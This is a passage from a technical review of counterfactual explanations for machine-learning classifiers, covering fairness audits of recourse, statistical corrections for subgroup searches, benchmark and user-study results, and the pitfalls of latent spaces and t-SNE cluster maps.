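On the Adult data, the hybrid list worked for 99 per cent of one racial group and 100 per cent of the other. The algorithm searched for changes that would produce these rates, so they describe the list and don't show that the two groups are equally far from the decision boundary. Suppose the smallest change that works has size 3 for one group and 9 for the other. A single change of size 9 might work for everyone, but it would hide the gap by requiring a larger change than the first group needs.

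Something similar may have happened with SSL, a criminal-justice dataset. NiCE, a method that explains one person at a time, found counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.051 for one gender and 0.101 for the other. The hybrid list nearly removed this difference, but its distances were 0.280 and 0.264. Part of the increase may reflect differences in which features each method could change. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* objects to measures that focus only on equality. Such a measure would favor the hybrid list here, even though its distances are larger for both genders.

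The paper acknowledges the danger of "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair. It therefore starts with classifiers trained for fairness, whose acceptance and error rates differ by less than 10 percentage points between groups. But the lender in the table above would stay within that limit despite its recourse bias.

### How a poor search creates or hides bias

An audit for recourse bias has to find the changes before it can compare their costs. Ley and colleagues argue that its conclusions are reliable only if it finds changes for as many people as possible and keeps the costs of those changes as low as possible. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong. In the last two rows, half of group B needs a change of 2 and the other half needs a change of 6, but the search finds changes only for the first half.

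| Problem with the search | True average cost, A and B | Reported cost, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an expensive change for B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 5 | reports a bias against B that doesn't exist |
| Finds an expensive change for A | 3 and 5 | 5 and 5 | misses a bias against B |
| Covers only half of B | 4 and 4 | 4 and 2 | reports a bias against A that doesn't exist |
| Covers only half of B | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 | misses a bias against B |

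Errors of this size are realistic. In Khouna and colleagues' experiments with tree ensembles, some heuristics returned changes several times as large as necessary. *Fair Recourse for All* also reports large differences between methods. On SSL, a method that moves people towards typical members of the desired class found valid counterfactuals for 72 per cent of one gender and 40 per cent of the other, while NiCE found them for everyone. An auditor who used only the first method might conclude that the model denies many more people of one gender a route to a better decision.

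*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) also found that fairness results varied between methods. It calls for experiments that separate the effects of the model, the training data and the recourse algorithm.

Low coverage can hide a disadvantage even when the search works correctly. Among the sales workers, the average cost for people whose prediction could change was the same for men and women. An audit that compared only these averages would have found no bias, despite the 32-point gap in coverage. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures of group fairness that account for trade-offs between cost and coverage and allow only feasible changes.

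FACTS avoids some of these problems because it tests the same change on both sexes. But "no recourses for this subgroup" means only that no change on FACTS's list reached the threshold. A rarer change, or one to a feature outside the subgroup's description, might have worked.

### Chance findings among many subgroups

On the Adult data, FACTS compared men and women in 12,880 subgroups, more than the 10,205 people who had received the unwanted prediction. With so many comparisons, some large gaps are likely to occur by chance. The never-married subgroup contained only about 140 people. If the change worked equally often for men and women in the wider population, samples of this size would show a gap of at least 11 points about one time in six.

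The problem is worse in COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, where FACTS compared 995 subgroups drawn from 745 people. Fifteen subgroups tied for the largest difference between white and Black defendants in the number of changes with at least 70 per cent coverage. One of them had seven such changes for white defendants and four for Black defendants, but the reported percentages imply that it contained only about two white and six Black defendants.

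Kavouras and colleagues report no correction for the number of subgroups searched. They present the bias against never-married men as an important finding that more statistical approaches had missed, but the evidence for it is weak. The overall pattern is more convincing. Among the tenth of subgroups with the largest gaps in coverage on the Adult data, 1,040 showed bias against women and 39 against men. However, the subgroups overlap, so these 1,040 results are not independent evidence.

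Statisticians who study differences in error rates have developed corrections that could also apply to differences in coverage. For each subgroup, they calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large if there were no real difference. If 1,000 subgroups have no real differences, about 50 will still have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

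$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k\alpha}{m},$$

and flags the first $k$ subgroups. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of false alarms.

Suppose five subgroups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Without a correction, an auditor would flag four. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags three. The Bonferroni correction flags only the first. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works in large samples for separate groups, and for overlapping groups when the outcome is yes or no.

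Like slices selected for their errors, subgroups selected for their large gaps need to be tested again on new data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) therefore forms its clusters on one part of the data and tests them on another, with a Bonferroni correction. *SubROC* (2025) also holds back data for testing and compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance.

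*meval* (2025) warns that comparing every pair of subgroups requires such a large correction that an audit may miss real differences that matter. Testing only a few subgroups reduces this problem, but the test is misleading if auditors choose them after seeing the results. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore judges methods by both the share of flags that are false and the share of real violations they detect.

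An audit of recourse should therefore report:

- **Coverage for each group**, measured on people whose data the auditor did not use in the search. Average costs should appear beside it.
- **The gap to the cheapest known change.** The auditor can run several methods, or an exact one where possible, and report how much more the audited changes cost in each group.
- **Group sizes and uncertainty.** In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a broad group of cardiac patients gave a stronger signal than its smaller subgroups, whose estimates were less certain.
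- **The number of subgroups and changes searched**, and how the auditor corrected for them.

### Does the choice of costs decide the verdict?

The choice of costs can reverse the result. Suppose the lender scores applicants by income minus one and a half times debt, in thousands of pounds, and requires a score of 30. It refuses two groups. The townspeople earn £21,000 and have no debt, so each needs to earn £9,000 more. The villagers are pensioners with £6,000 of debt and incomes fixed at £30,000, so each needs to clear the debt. If £10,000 of income or £4,000 of debt counts as 1, the townspeople's change costs 0.9 and the villagers' costs 1.5, which suggests a bias against the villagers. If debts varied twice as much in the lender's records, £8,000 of debt would count as 1 and the villagers' change would cost 0.75. The audit would then find a bias against the townspeople, although the model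 and the applicants in both groups were the same.

This also affects real audits. In the FACTS experiments, getting married counted as 10 units of effort, because Kavouras and colleagues gave marital status and relationship weights of 5 each. Men and women in the never-married subgroup had equal coverage when effort was limited to 5, but there was an 11-point gap when the limit was 10. Kavouras and colleagues describe the weights as only indicative.

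An auditor can instead ignore how difficult the changes are and compare coverage, or count the changes that work for enough people. But the auditor must still choose the list of changes and the threshold. Among married, full-time clerical workers in the private sector, Kavouras and colleagues found that white men had six more changes with at least 70 per cent coverage than white women did. Most of the men's changes had exactly 70 per cent coverage, so each of those would have dropped out of the count if it had worked for one fewer man. The overall gap in coverage between these men and women was only 0.04 percentage points.

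Auditors can also try to learn the costs from people. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists this as a common approach, along with simple distances and changes in a person's percentile rank. But *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* notes that detailed data on users' costs are rarely available and proposes a search that allows for uncertain costs.

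A single cost function may be unfair even if people agree on it. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* points out that equal distances may not be enough, because groups can differ in their ability to act. For example, working ten more hours a week is harder for someone who cares for a relative. FACTS gives a change the same cost for every member of a subgroup, which simplifies comparisons but ignores such differences.

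The auditor can still test whether the verdict depends on how difficult each change is assumed to be, by choosing several plausible sets of difficulty scores in advance and reporting the result for each. If one group is worse off under all of them, the finding is much stronger. If the verdict varies, the report should describe the changes each group would need to make. Readers would then have to judge whether it is harder for the lender's townspeople to earn £9,000 more or for its pensioners to pay off £6,000.

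## How do these explanations perform in benchmarks and with users?

Most results so far come from papers that introduced the methods they tested, and each paper used its own data, models and search limits. These choices can change the results a great deal. For a neural network on the HELOC credit data, GLOBE-CE worked for 93 per cent of refused applicants in tests by Ley and colleagues and for all of them in tests by Furman and colleagues. It worked for an average of 47 per cent in the 2026 version of *GLANCE*, where Kavouras and colleagues limited it to four fixed changes.

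### The CEL benchmark

In *CEL*, Furman and colleagues reduce this problem by running 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression. Ten of the methods explain single inputs. AReS, which gives a list of rules, and GLOBE-CE explain all inputs at once. GLANCE, which looks for a few fixed changes, and T-CREx, which extracts rules from trees, explain groups. GLANCE is also run with a single group, so that it too explains all inputs at once.

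The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation. Furman and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, train the classifiers on four of them and explain inputs from the fifth, then repeat this until each part has had its turn. The classification results are averages over a logistic regression and a small neural network. Most of the results for the global and group methods appear as box plots, which the paper summarises in words:

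| Method | Explains | Validity | Distance from original | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | everyone | moderate, 17% on Adult | smaller, when it succeeds | lowest of the three |
| GLOBE-CE | everyone | perfect or nearly so | small | varies widely |
| GLANCE, one group | everyone | perfect or nearly so | larger | varies widely |
| GLANCE, several groups | groups | high | larger than T-CREx | lower than T-CREx |
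| T-CREx | groups | very low | small, when it succeeds | higher than GLANCE |

AReS also changed more features than the other two global methods. The small distances of AReS and T-CREx may partly reflect their low validity.

The "validity collapse" that Furman and colleagues report is a problem with AReS, at least as the benchmark ran it, and not with global explanations in general. They attribute the collapse to making one rule serve a whole population, and conclude that explaining groups avoids it. Their example is AReS on the Adult census data. AReS does seem to be weak on these data, because Kavouras and colleagues found that its faster version covered only 6 to 12 per cent of people. But GLOBE-CE and one-group GLANCE also explain everyone at once, and they had almost perfect validity.

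Furman and colleagues' explanation of why AReS did worse in their benchmark is also doubtful. They describe AReS as looking for a single fixed change and GLANCE as letting the size of the change vary. But in the original papers, AReS returns a set of rules for different subgroups, and GLANCE's changes are fixed. Either the descriptions are wrong or the benchmark tested different versions of these methods.

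A fairer comparison would run one method with a single group and then with several. Furman and colleagues published these figures for GLANCE, using a neural network, in the 2024 paper that introduced their own group method. The table gives validity, with the average number of groups in brackets.

| Dataset | GLANCE, one group | GLANCE, several groups | T-CREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 100% | 96% (2) | 100% (2.4) |
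| Digits | 30% | 100% (4) | 100% (91) |
| HELOC | 97% | 95% (10) | 94% (27) |
| Law | 97% | 95% (2) | 79% (5) |
| Moons | 68% | 84% (3) | 83% (6) |
| Wine | 57% | 84% (2) | 100% (15) |

Splitting the data helped on the three datasets where a single change had failed for many inputs. On the other three, validity was already at least 97 per cent, and splitting lowered it slightly. This supports the benchmark's conclusion that groups help, but only when no single change suits everyone.

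The results for T-CREx are harder to interpret. Its validity was at least 79 per cent on all six datasets in this table, but *CEL*, which includes the same six, reports very low success rates. T-CREx's distances in the earlier paper also look too small. On Blobs, which has only two features, its counterfactuals were 0.01 from the original inputs on average, compared with 0.23 for Wachter and colleagues' search for the closest counterfactual. A search in two dimensions is unlikely to return counterfactuals about 20 times farther away than necessary, so the two figures probably measure different things. Given these discrepancies, neither paper is a good basis for judging T-CREx.

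GLANCE's counterfactuals were less plausible than those of methods that explain one input at a time. Furman and colleagues explain that a change that works for the centre of a group can push members at the edge into regions with little real data. Using more groups would reduce this problem but give the user more explanations to read.

Furman and colleagues, who created the benchmark, also develop counterfactual methods. They list PPCEF, one of the 14 methods, as partly their own work, and it was among the best at combining validity with plausibility. The benchmark measures plausibility with a normalizing flow, the same type of model that PPCEF uses to search for plausible counterfactuals, so the measure may favour PPCEF. This doesn't affect the comparison of GLANCE with T-CREx, and the benchmark doesn't include Furman and colleagues' own group method.

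The benchmark also omits group methods that use a latent space, such as GLAM-CLUE. C-CHVAE performs well, but it explains one input at a time, so its results are only weak evidence of how those methods would perform.

### From sick cows to census records

Even a valid, plausible change that is easy to make may not help people understand a model. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 review which found that researchers had directly tested only about 7 per cent of counterfactual methods with users. Their experiment is the most detailed study of how people respond to group counterfactual explanations.

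The idea came from work on mastitis, an inflammation of the udder in dairy cows. Its onset is hard to predict, so farmers may give antibiotics to healthy cows as well as sick ones, which encourages resistance. Researchers have therefore built models that predict which cows will fall ill, so that farmers can isolate and treat them. A counterfactual explanation for one cow might be that the model would have predicted a healthy week if her white blood-cell count had been below 100 units.

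Focus groups showed that farmers would often see predictions for several similar cows at once. Suppose the model predicts that five cows with counts of about 100 will fall ill. Separate explanations might give a target of 19 for the first cow and 74 for the second, while a group explanation could give 54 for all five. The farmers thought shared explanations would give them more insight into patterns of illness in the herd and help them make decisions about it as a whole.

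Warren and colleagues recruited 207 people online for the experiment, rather than farmers. They used the Adult census data because most people know something about what affects income, just as farmers know something about cows. In the training phase, participants predicted whether each of 40 people earned over $50,000, then saw the classifier's answer and an explanation. These 40 people formed eight sets of five similar cases, which appeared in random order. In the test phase, participants made predictions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

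In the first of three conditions, 68 participants saw a separate counterfactual for each person in the training phase. In the second, 70 saw the same target values for all five people in a set, such as 50 hours a week and a bachelor's degree. In the third, 69 saw these shared values and a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. The separate and shared counterfactuals required changes of similar size.

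| Average result | Separate | Shared | Shared with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the test phase | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust in the system | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The last two rows are total scores over eight questions. The gap in accuracy between separate and shared explanations is about one correct answer in 40. Warren and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. Across both phases, they found no significant effect of the type of explanation (p = .840). Participants' improvement also did not differ significantly between conditions (p = .203). The published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about .36 for the test phase alone.

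Participants improved between the two phases, from 79.5 to 82.9 per cent on average. Warren and colleagues had predicted that explanations would have this benefit. But everyone also saw the correct answers during training and had 40 rounds of practice, and the cases in the test phase involved different people. The study had no condition with feedback but no explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the improvement.

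### Was the improvement "definite"?

Warren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that group counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements" in understanding. They rely on Page's trend test, which asks whether scores rise in a predicted order, here from separate to shared to shared with a hint. For each of the 40 test items, the test ranks the conditions from 1 (least accurate) to 3 (most accurate). If the ranks in the predicted order are $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, the item adds

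$$R_1+2R_2+3R_3=12+(R_3-R_1)$$

to the total. The two sides are equal because the three ranks always add up to 6. Chance alone would give a total of about 480 over 40 items, and a perfect trend would give 560. The actual total was 500, with a p-value of .013.

With three conditions, the test depends only on the ranks of the first and last, as the right-hand side shows, so it can give a significant result even when the middle condition scores lowest. This happened for confidence and satisfaction. Accuracy was highest in the middle condition, and only trust rose in the predicted order.

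The test also treats the 40 items as separate pieces of evidence, although the same people answered all of them. If people in the hint condition happened to be slightly better guessers than those in the first condition, they would tend to do better on every item, and the test could show a trend because of this difference alone. The analysis of variance compares people instead of items, so it allows for such differences, and it showed no effect.

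Warren and colleagues suggest that participants did too well from the start to improve much. Accuracy was about 80 per cent in the training phase, probably because people know that education and long hours tend to go with higher incomes. This may have made differences harder to detect, but participants still failed to answer about seven of the 40 test items correctly, so they had some room to improve.

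The published results also seem to contain an error. The analyses of confidence and satisfaction both report F = 1.424 and p = .243, although the two measures have different scales and averages. Recalculating F from the published averages and standard deviations reproduces the reported value for trust, 1.496, but gives about 1.29 for confidence (p ≈ .28) and 2.90 for satisfaction (p ≈ .06). The evidence of a difference in satisfaction is therefore stronger than the paper reports. But satisfaction was highest in the condition with the hint, and nobody received separate counterfactuals with a hint, so the hint itself may have made the difference.

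The experiment may also have made group explanations less useful than they would be on a farm, because participants saw the five similar people scattered among 35 others, whereas a farmer could look at five similar cows together. In the training phase, participants tended to be more accurate on sets whose members happened to appear closer together. The correlations between accuracy and the gaps between members were −0.43 with separate explanations, −0.38 with shared ones and −0.69 with the hint. Warren and colleagues therefore recommend showing the members of a group one after another. This is sensible, but each correlation is based on only eight sets, and none is statistically significant.

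The study by Warren and colleagues doesn't show that group counterfactuals improve understanding, but it can't rule out a small benefit, because they chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect.

### Can auditors find bias with these explanations?

Two studies gave explanations to people who were looking for bias. The smaller one had 21 participants and accompanied the original AReS paper. According to Warren and colleagues, it reports that AReS's summaries can help developers detect bias, but it is unclear whether the differences were statistically significant or whether the study was large enough to detect them.

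Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and gave half of them explanations from AReS and the other half explanations from GLOBE-CE. Each participant looked at explanations of two models and said whether they saw a recourse bias and why. Seven participants failed a question that checked their understanding of the concepts. After removing them and making the groups equal in size, Ley and colleagues analysed the answers of 16 people.

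In the first model, getting a job and property had a cost of 3 for women and 2 for men, while getting healthcare had a cost of 1. Of the rejected applicants, 90 per cent of the women needed only healthcare, and 90 per cent of the men needed a job and property. If healthcare had the same cost for both sexes and the remaining 10 per cent of each group needed the other change, the average cost was 1.2 for women and 1.9 for men. Someone who compared only the rules would therefore conclude that the model's recourse was biased against women, even though the average cost was higher for men.

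The second model was a support vector machine, for which Ley and colleagues could calculate the smallest possible changes exactly. This model had a recourse bias against foreign workers.

| Model | AReS: saw a bias | AReS: described it correctly | GLOBE-CE: saw a bias | GLOBE-CE: described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Second | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

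The difference in correct descriptions for the first model is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people (p ≈ .001 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence for the second model is weaker (p ≈ .08).

The first result may be due to how the explanations were presented. GLOBE-CE's explanations showed how many people each change applied to, which participants needed to know to find the bias. Adding the same numbers to AReS's rules might have helped just as much. In the second model, AReS's problem was its search, which found larger changes than necessary, while GLOBE-CE's changes were close to the smallest possible.

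Both models were biased, so the study can't show how often participants would report a bias in a fair one. This matters because seven of the eight AReS users were confident enough to report a bias in the first model but couldn't describe it correctly. An auditor who misidentifies a bias might try to correct the model in the wrong direction.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people, mostly PhD students and machine-learning researchers, which global explanations they preferred. In the first part, participants ranked the results of GLANCE with three actions, GLOBE-CE with three actions, and GLOBE-CE with its usual varying lengths, which produced 58 to 526 separate actions. In a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it, GLANCE received 473 points, the varying-length version of GLOBE-CE 277 and the three-action version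 241.

Participants preferred GLANCE's short list to the full version of GLOBE-CE, even though GLOBE-CE worked for more people and with smaller changes. But the study counted every length as a separate action, which produced a list of 526 instructions. Ley and colleagues intended users to read one direction and a summary of the lengths, so the comparison may make GLOBE-CE seem harder to read than it is.

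In the second part, participants chose between pairs of anonymous methods. When a competitor had better average coverage and cost, 74.5 per cent still chose GLANCE, explaining that its results varied less. When neither method was better on both measures, 71.5 per cent chose GLANCE. More than half of participants said they cared most about how many people an explanation worked for, and some found costs hard to interpret without knowing more about the setting.

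The study shows only that researchers prefer GLANCE's explanations, though Kavouras and colleagues present it as confirmation that they are more interpretable. Participants didn't have to predict the model's answers, find a bias or use an action, so we don't know whether the short lists would help them do any of these things.

### Ranges instead of single values

A more recent experiment tested regions with users, although each explanation was for a single input. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model. Participants received either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. The last type resembles the boxes of Maragno and colleagues.

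The experiment had three parts. In the first, participants saw the model's predicted price and the explanation before estimating the true price. Those who received ranges made smaller errors than those who received no explanation, a statistically significant difference. For those who received single counterfactuals, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .079). In the second part, participants saw only the features of each house and estimated both its true price and the model's prediction. The four groups did not differ significantly.

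In the third part, participants chose whether to use the model's prediction or their own estimate. Those who had received ranges chose the model's prediction significantly more often than those without explanations when they could see all ten features of the house. When three were hidden, all groups chose it at similar rates.

Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors in the first part as a sign that participants understood the model better. But participants could see the model's prediction, so they could reduce their errors by moving their answers closer to it. The third part suggests that people who saw ranges were more willing to do this. Predicting the model's output without help tests understanding more directly, and ranges made no significant difference to how well participants did that.

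The paper's analysis found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so it doesn't support the paper's further claim that ranges were clearly superior to the others. One type differed significantly from the control group and another narrowly didn't, but this is not evidence that those two types differ from each other.

### What the studies have not measured

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell where a group explanation stops applying. Someone who learns that working 50 hours and having a bachelor's degree would change the prediction for five similar people may assume the same changes would work for everyone. Warren and colleagues' test phase measured whether participants could predict new people's incomes, but not whether they knew which of those people the shared change would work for. Johnson and colleagues' study of error slices came closer,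 because it checked students' descriptions of a group against new photographs.

The experiments also kept the grouping fixed. Nobody has compared how people respond when the same model's explanations are grouped by branch, by age or by an algorithm, even though the choice of grouping can determine whether a reader sees a difference. None of the experiments tested a group explanation that came from a latent space.

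The farmers' idea has also not been tested with farmers. Researchers could show them group explanations for some cows and separate explanations for others, then ask how the model's prediction would change if a new cow had the recommended cell count. If some of the new cows came from outside the group, where the shared target doesn't work, the answers would show whether farmers had learned something about the model or had only remembered the target.

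## What can a region-based explanation not tell a user about the model?

A user can fully understand a region-based explanation and still draw a false conclusion about the model, because what they learned may be true of the data, the autoencoder or the search instead. Running a few more inputs through the model would often reveal the mistake.

### Features that rise together

Suppose a lender's classifier approves anyone who earns at least £45,000 and uses no other feature. In the lender's records, people earn about £3,000 more for each extra year of education. An analyst trains an autoencoder on these records and finds a latent step that gets a group of refused applicants approved. A typical member of the group earns £30,000 and has 12 years of education. After the step, the decoded applicant earns £45,000 and has 17 years of education. The change is valid and plausible, but a user who reads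 "earn more and study longer" will probably wrongly conclude that the classifier uses education.

The latent step supplies only the first two rows of this table, where three quite different classifiers give the same answers.

| Income | Education | Uses income only | Accepts either | Requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 12 years | refused | refused | refused |
| £45,000 | 17 years | approved | approved | approved |
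| £45,000 | 12 years | approved | approved | refused |
| £30,000 | 17 years | refused | approved | refused |

Changing each feature alone gives the last two rows and exposes the error. If the classifier requires both changes, each single change fails, and a user might think that neither feature matters. It helps to also start from the altered applicant and restore one feature at a time. With ten altered features, the two tests take 20 model runs per applicant, though they can still miss more complicated combinations.

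One objection is that few real people earn £45,000 with 12 years of education, so the classifier's prediction there may be an accident of training. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses this issue for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. The "interventional" version changes a feature without changing the others, while the "observational" version accounts for correlations. The paper favours the interventional version for loan applicants, who want to know why the model made its prediction, and finds it better at identifying changes that alter the prediction. For biologists looking for real relationships, the observational version recovered more of the true features from a sparse model. Likewise, "earn more and study longer" may interest a sociologist who studies high earners, but it misleads an applicant.

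Correlations in the reference data can distort an explanation even if the model hasn't learned them. In an experiment on artificial data, *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) found that Shapley values seemed to shrink when two features were correlated. Explaining the same model with uncorrelated reference data made the values look essentially normal again.

### Whose latent space is it?

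A latent step is better evidence about a model if the latent space is part of that model. In Haselhoff and colleagues' GdVAE, for example, the classifier works directly on the latent codes. TGT explains an encoder, so the encoder's latent space is what the user wants to understand. Even then, the codes may contain information about education that the model doesn't use for decisions.

C-CHVAE, REVISE and GLAM-CLUE use an autoencoder trained separately from the classifier. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object that the autoencoder then determines which explanations count as realistic. The result therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier.

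Ley and colleagues raise a related objection, that TGT and GLAM-CLUE aim at training data instead of the model's decision boundary and can therefore fail. Suppose the approved applicants earn £55,000 on average and have about 20 years of education. A translation from the typical refused applicant to this average adds £25,000 of income and eight years of education, although £15,000 of income would have been enough. The objection is fair to GLAM-CLUE, which is meant to explain a classifier's uncertainty, but less fair to TGT, which has no decision boundary to find.

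An analyst can test how much an explanation depends on the classifier by giving the classifier random weights and repeating the procedure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about verbal descriptions of a language model's internal activity, cites earlier work on this test. A method that gives the same output after randomisation explains nothing about the model. If the lender's latent space has only one axis, every possible step moves income and education together, whatever the classifier does. The paper also suggests grading an explanation by the share of its predictions about new inputs that are correct. For instance, the explanation "More education is enough for approval" wrongly predicts the result in the last row of the table.

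### Faithful or plausible?

A counterfactual can resemble real data without being faithful to the model. Altmeyer and colleagues call it faithful if it fits what the model has learned about the desired class. To estimate this, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the model's score for the class. They then measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness by its distance from the resulting samples. Their method, ECCCo, searches for counterfactuals with a high score and low uncertainty, and needs no separate autoencoder.

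The table gives their results for California house prices. Lower is better in both columns. The "joint" networks also learned to generate data, while the ordinary ones learned only to classify.

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
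| Joint | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

With the ordinary networks, REVISE's counterfactuals were by far the most realistic but hardly more faithful than those of the simplest search. A user who saw only them would think the networks had learned more about houses than they had. With the joint networks, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that realism and faithfulness are compatible when the model has learned the data well, which is the best defence of latent search. However, the faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, because ECCCo raises the same score that is used to generate the measure's samples.

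*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains models so that their faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. This may help someone building a model, but not an auditor who has to explain one already in use.

### Distances and axes in a latent space

Two autoencoders can assign different latent codes to the same input. In the lender's original latent space, codes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 decode to incomes of £30,000, £36,000 and £42,000, with debts of £10,000, £7,500 and £5,000. Another autoencoder could store the square of each code and take the square root before decoding. It would reproduce every applicant equally well.

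| Change in the applicant | Step in the original codes | Step in the squared codes |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 to £36,000, debt £10,000 to £7,500 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| £36,000 to £42,000, debt £7,500 to £5,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In their counterfactuals, two applicants each earn £6,000 more and owe £2,500 less. These changes are the same latent step in the autoencoder's original codes, but different steps when the codes are squared. Whether a group shares a latent step therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

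*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) shows the same problem with real data on gene activity. Retraining a model from scratch produced similar clusters, but the distances between them changed significantly.

As with distances, it is uncertain what the axes of a latent space represent, since one axis may mix several real factors, such as income and age. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee the "disentangled" space researchers often hope for, in which each axis corresponds to one factor. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a coding that separates the factors and one that mixes them can produce the same inputs with the same probabilities, so more data would not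 reveal which is right. Suitable assumptions about the model and the data may still lead to a useful coding in practice, but the analyst should state them.

A partial remedy is to measure a latent step by what it decodes to, using what mathematicians call a Riemannian metric. For a small step $\delta$ from the code $z$, the length becomes

$$\sqrt{\delta^T J(z)^T J(z)\,\delta},$$

where $J(z)$ is the matrix of the decoder's slopes. With the decoder $g(z)=(z,z^2)$, moving from 0 to 1 has a length of about 1.48 and moving from 1 to 2 a length of about 3.17, although the codes differ by 1 in both cases. If another autoencoder relabels the codes, its slopes change to match and these lengths stay the same. Syrota and colleagues prove that shortest-path distances measured in this way agree between any two models that generate the same data, under certain conditions. One condition is that no two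 codes decode to the same input, which some common autoencoders don't satisfy.

*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* uses this kind of length to guide the search, and penalises entering parts of the latent space where the decoder is uncertain. On the Adult census data, this reduced the average distance from a counterfactual to the closest training example from 0.20 to 0.04 after 50 steps. It also made the search slower, as the share of predictions that changed fell from 99 to 70 per cent after 50 steps, but recovered to 96 per cent after 100.

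The correction still depends on how the analyst measures distance between inputs. If the analyst doubles the weight on debt, every latent length that involves debt changes. The correction also doesn't give the latent axes a meaning. Users can protect themselves by asking the analyst to retrain the autoencoder several times and compare the decoded changes rather than the latent vectors.

### Clusters on a flat map

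Plumb and colleagues chose their clusters by looking at two-dimensional maps from an encoder based on t-SNE. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that such a map can make weak clusters look strong. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into probabilities,

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

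and then arranges the points on the map to match them. The number $\sigma_i$ sets how far a neighbourhood extends. If we add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, each exponential is multiplied by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. The probabilities don't change, so neither does the map.

Suppose points are a distance of 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. If we add 100 to each squared distance, the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, divides the difference between the two distances by the larger one. It falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE still draws the same two clear clusters. Data could have this form if every cell differed from all the others in some large way unrelated to its type.

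Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for 2,638 blood cells, probably the same cells on which Lu and colleagues compared *ACE* with TGT. The impostor's map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the real data. They also found that adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters could destroy the clusters on the map.

The theorems concern ordinary t-SNE, so they may not apply exactly to Plumb and colleagues' neural-network version. The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE does reveal clusters that are compact and well separated. Such a map is therefore more reliable about which points are neighbours than about how distinct the clusters are. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters even on maps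 that don't preserve them. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) offers an alternative that finds the clusters first, maps each one separately and tries to keep the distances between them in proportion.

The simplest check is to calculate the silhouette score from the original features before explaining the difference between two clusters. If the score is close to zero, there may be little difference to explain.

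### Changes that nobody can see

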